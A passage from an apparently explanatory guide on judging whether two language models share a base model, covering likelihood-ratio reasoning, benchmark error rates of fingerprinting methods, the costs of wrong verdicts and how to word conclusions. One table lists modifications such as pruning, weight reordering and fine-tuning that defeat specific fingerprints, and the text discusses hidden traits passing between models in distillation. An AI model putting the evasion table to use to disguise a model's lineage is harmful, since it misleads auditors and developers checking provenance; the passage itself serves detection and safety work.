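| Tokenizers match | 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Traits transfer | 5 | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |

Multiplying the two ratios is reasonable here. The unrelated Pythia models used to calculate the ratio of 5 all had the same tokenizer, so that ratio already accounts for the tokenizer match.

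Most of the confidence in this verdict comes from the trait-transfer result. If the developer's unrelated models passed traits to one another as often as models with a shared base do, that result would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds would stay at 1.5 to 1 and the probability at 60%. An outsider may have no way to check this, because it requires pairs of models from the same developer that are known to be unrelated.

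The probability also depends on the prior. If the developer usually pretrains a new base for each release, prior odds of 1 to 4 might be more suitable, and the same two results would give a probability of 65%. With prior odds of 3 to 1, perhaps because a staff member mentioned reusing an older model, they would give 96%. The investigator should publish this range, because a single figure of 88% would make the assumptions look more certain than they are.

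A failed transfer would have changed the verdict less than a successful one. If failure were twice as likely without a shared base as with one, it would have lowered the odds of a shared base from 1.5:1 to 0.75:1, a probability of 43%.

### How the methods compare on common benchmarks

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a method's error rates, but researchers have usually tested different methods on different models. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark for comparing methods on the same models. It has 149 model instances from seven bases. The researchers paired each instance with 13 possible ancestors and tested eight methods on the resulting 1,937 pairs.

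The table shows the share of related pairs each method detected when its threshold wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. The last two columns are ratios calculated from those rates. For example, a positive REEF result favors a shared base by 63.4%/1%, or 63 to 1, and a negative result counts against one by 99%/36.6%, or 2.7 to 1.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Ratio for a positive result | Ratio against, for a negative result |
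|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weight spread | Variation of weights by layer | 99.2% | 99 | 124 |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 94.3% | 94 | 17 |
| REEF | Internal representations | 63.4% | 63 | 2.7 |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | 37.4% | 37 | 1.6 |
| MET | Distributions of replies | 35.6% | 36 | 1.5 |
| SEF | Average meaning of replies | 28.2% | 28 | 1.4 |
| LLMmap | Replies to chosen prompts | 25.3% | 25 | 1.3 |
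| TRAP | Replies to prompts optimized on the ancestor | 22.7% | 23 | 1.3 |

The last four methods need only replies from the suspect model. A positive result from any of them could be useful, but a negative one is almost no evidence against a shared base.

The ratios for positive results hold only if the false-alarm rate is really 1%. A positive REEF result has a ratio of 63 with a threshold tuned on LeaFBench, but it had a ratio of 1 in Tang, Wu and colleagues' trial, which used a threshold of 0.5. The attention-weight score did best on LeaFBench but proved unreliable in the Huawei dispute.

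Only 65 of LeaFBench's 149 instances also have different weights from one another. The other 84 are instruction-tuned models run with different prompts, sampling settings or added documents, which make no difference to a method that reads weights. This may be why HuRef found 94.3% of related pairs on the full benchmark but only 88.8% in the SELF trial, which used the 65 distinct models.

The benchmark's labels suit an investigation of shared bases because Shao and colleagues group distilled models by the student's base, not by the teacher.

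Later trials support the gap between weight-based and behavioural methods, with Stemma as the main exception. In the main trial by Zhang and colleagues, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with 1% false alarms. At those rates, a positive result is about 88 times as likely if two models share a base than if they don't, and a negative result is about 8 times as likely if they don't. In the same trial, LLMmap detected 10.2% of related pairs and ZeroPrint detected 19.4%. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduced ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's replies change when the prompt changes slightly, and tested it on LeaFBench.

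Some headline results come from easier tests than deciding whether two particular models share a base. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used the internal directions associated with refusing requests to match all 76 descendants to the right one of six bases. But each model's true base was on the list, so the test didn't show how often the method would wrongly choose a base for a model descended from none of them. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' likely tokens, found that related models were more alike on average than unrelated ones, with a p-value below 0.0001. But its AUC was 0.859, so an unrelated pair would score higher than a related one about one time in seven.

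The methods also differ in which modifications make them fail. In the next table, direct weight similarity is the cosine similarity of two models' corresponding weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues developed TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes a model's internal representation. It correctly classified all 770 pairs in their main trial. Figures are similarity scores from their experiments, except those marked AUC, which come from LeaFBench.

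| Modification | Methods it defeats or weakens | Methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 700 billion tokens of further training | HuRef (0.02), direct weight similarity (0.51 to 0.53) | TrFP (above 0.99), unit matching |
| Pruning whole units or layers | Direct weight similarity (0.02 to 0.03), HuRef (0.29 to 0.57) | TrFP (0.88 to 1.00), usually the robust test |
| Reordering the weights | Direct weight similarity (0.04 to 0.09), unit matching | HuRef and TrFP (above 0.99), the robust test |
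| Ordinary fine-tuning | LLMmap, MET, SEF and TRAP (AUC 0.51 to 0.62) | HuRef and attention-weight spread (AUC 0.98), Stemma |
| A different system prompt | LLMmap, MET, SEF and TRAP (AUC 0.59 to 0.76) | All weight-based methods, Stemma |

These scores can differ between implementations. Three papers report HuRef scores of 0.34, 0.26 and 0.02 for the same pair, Code Llama and Llama 2. The scores for pairs known to be related or unrelated should therefore come from the same code as the score for the disputed pair.

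The choice of unrelated comparison models also matters. Li, Tong and colleagues trained descendants of one small base and models from a different base on the same new text, and concluded that existing fingerprints largely reflected similar training text rather than shared descent. If a disputed model specialises in code, some of the unrelated comparison models should too.

### The costs of a wrong answer

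A wrong "no" can lead a developer to train a student model on the outputs of a teacher that shares its base without checking for hidden traits. A wrong "yes" can lead the developer to discard useful data or run unnecessary checks. Publishing a wrong "yes" can also damage another company's reputation, as the false allegation against Upstage could have done.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage tool can make, and they accept more missed relationships to avoid it. That is sensible for a public tool, but it may be the wrong balance for a private safety decision. Let p be the probability of a shared base, N the cost of a wrong "no" and Y the cost of a wrong "yes". Acting as if the models share a base has the lower expected cost when

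p / (1 − p) > Y / N.

If missing a hidden trait is ten times as bad as running an unnecessary check, the developer should run the check whenever the probability that the models share a base is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a false public accusation is 20 times as bad as failing to make a true one, the investigator should publish only when that probability is above 20/21, or about 95%. A probability of 60% would therefore justify training a control student but not accusing anyone.

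A behavioural score, even one above 95%, should not be the only basis for an accusation. Zhang and colleagues advise against using Stemma alone for attribution or enforcement and recommend considering it alongside documents, development records and other technical evidence.

When modelDNA can't calculate one of its scores, it substitutes the average for unrelated models. This pushes the result toward "unrelated", although Bin Adil and Aamir describe it as neutral. It makes a false accusation less likely and a missed relationship more likely. In an odds calculation, a test that nobody could run should have a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

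Qiu and colleagues propose using their test's p-value as a "non-infringement score", but a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance that a model is independent. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates, whereas exact p-values would average 0.5. It may still separate these models well from those with one.

### Wording the verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. This wording avoids an accusation, but it is too vague on its own, since a weak test could give results consistent with both a shared base and independence. The tool therefore prints the scores of unrelated models beside each result. It treats a probability of at least 90% as a match and one between 50% and 90% as suggestive.

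Those probabilities are less reliable than they look. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted them to artificial examples, then tested the tool on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs of real models. It made no false matches at the 90% threshold, but with only 107 unrelated pairs, the actual rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. They advise trusting the tool's rankings and its verdicts at a set threshold more than its exact probabilities.

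A useful verdict gives the probability, the main evidence, the assumption that matters most and what would change the conclusion. These examples use invented results, and the cut-offs are only a suggestion:

| Confidence | Model wording |
|---|---|
| High (95% or more) | "Models A and B very probably share a base. Their hidden units match in all 32 blocks, and none of 300 unrelated pairs showed a comparable match. Records of separate pretraining runs from the same random weights would change this conclusion." |
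| Moderate (75% to 95%) | "Models A and B probably share a base, with an estimated probability of 88%. This depends mainly on trait transfer between them. Without that result, the estimate would be 60%. Similar transfer between unrelated models from this developer would weaken the conclusion." |
| Low (25% to 75%) | "It is uncertain whether models A and B share a base. Their tokenizers match, but this developer often reuses its tokenizer. The estimated probability is 60%. Anyone training one model on the other's outputs should test the student for hidden traits." |

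Below 25%, the investigator can use the same form to report that the models probably do not share a base, but should also state how often the test detects known relatives with as much further training as the disputed model. If the test detects only a quarter of such relatives, a negative result belongs in the "uncertain" row unless other evidence also suggests that the models have different bases.
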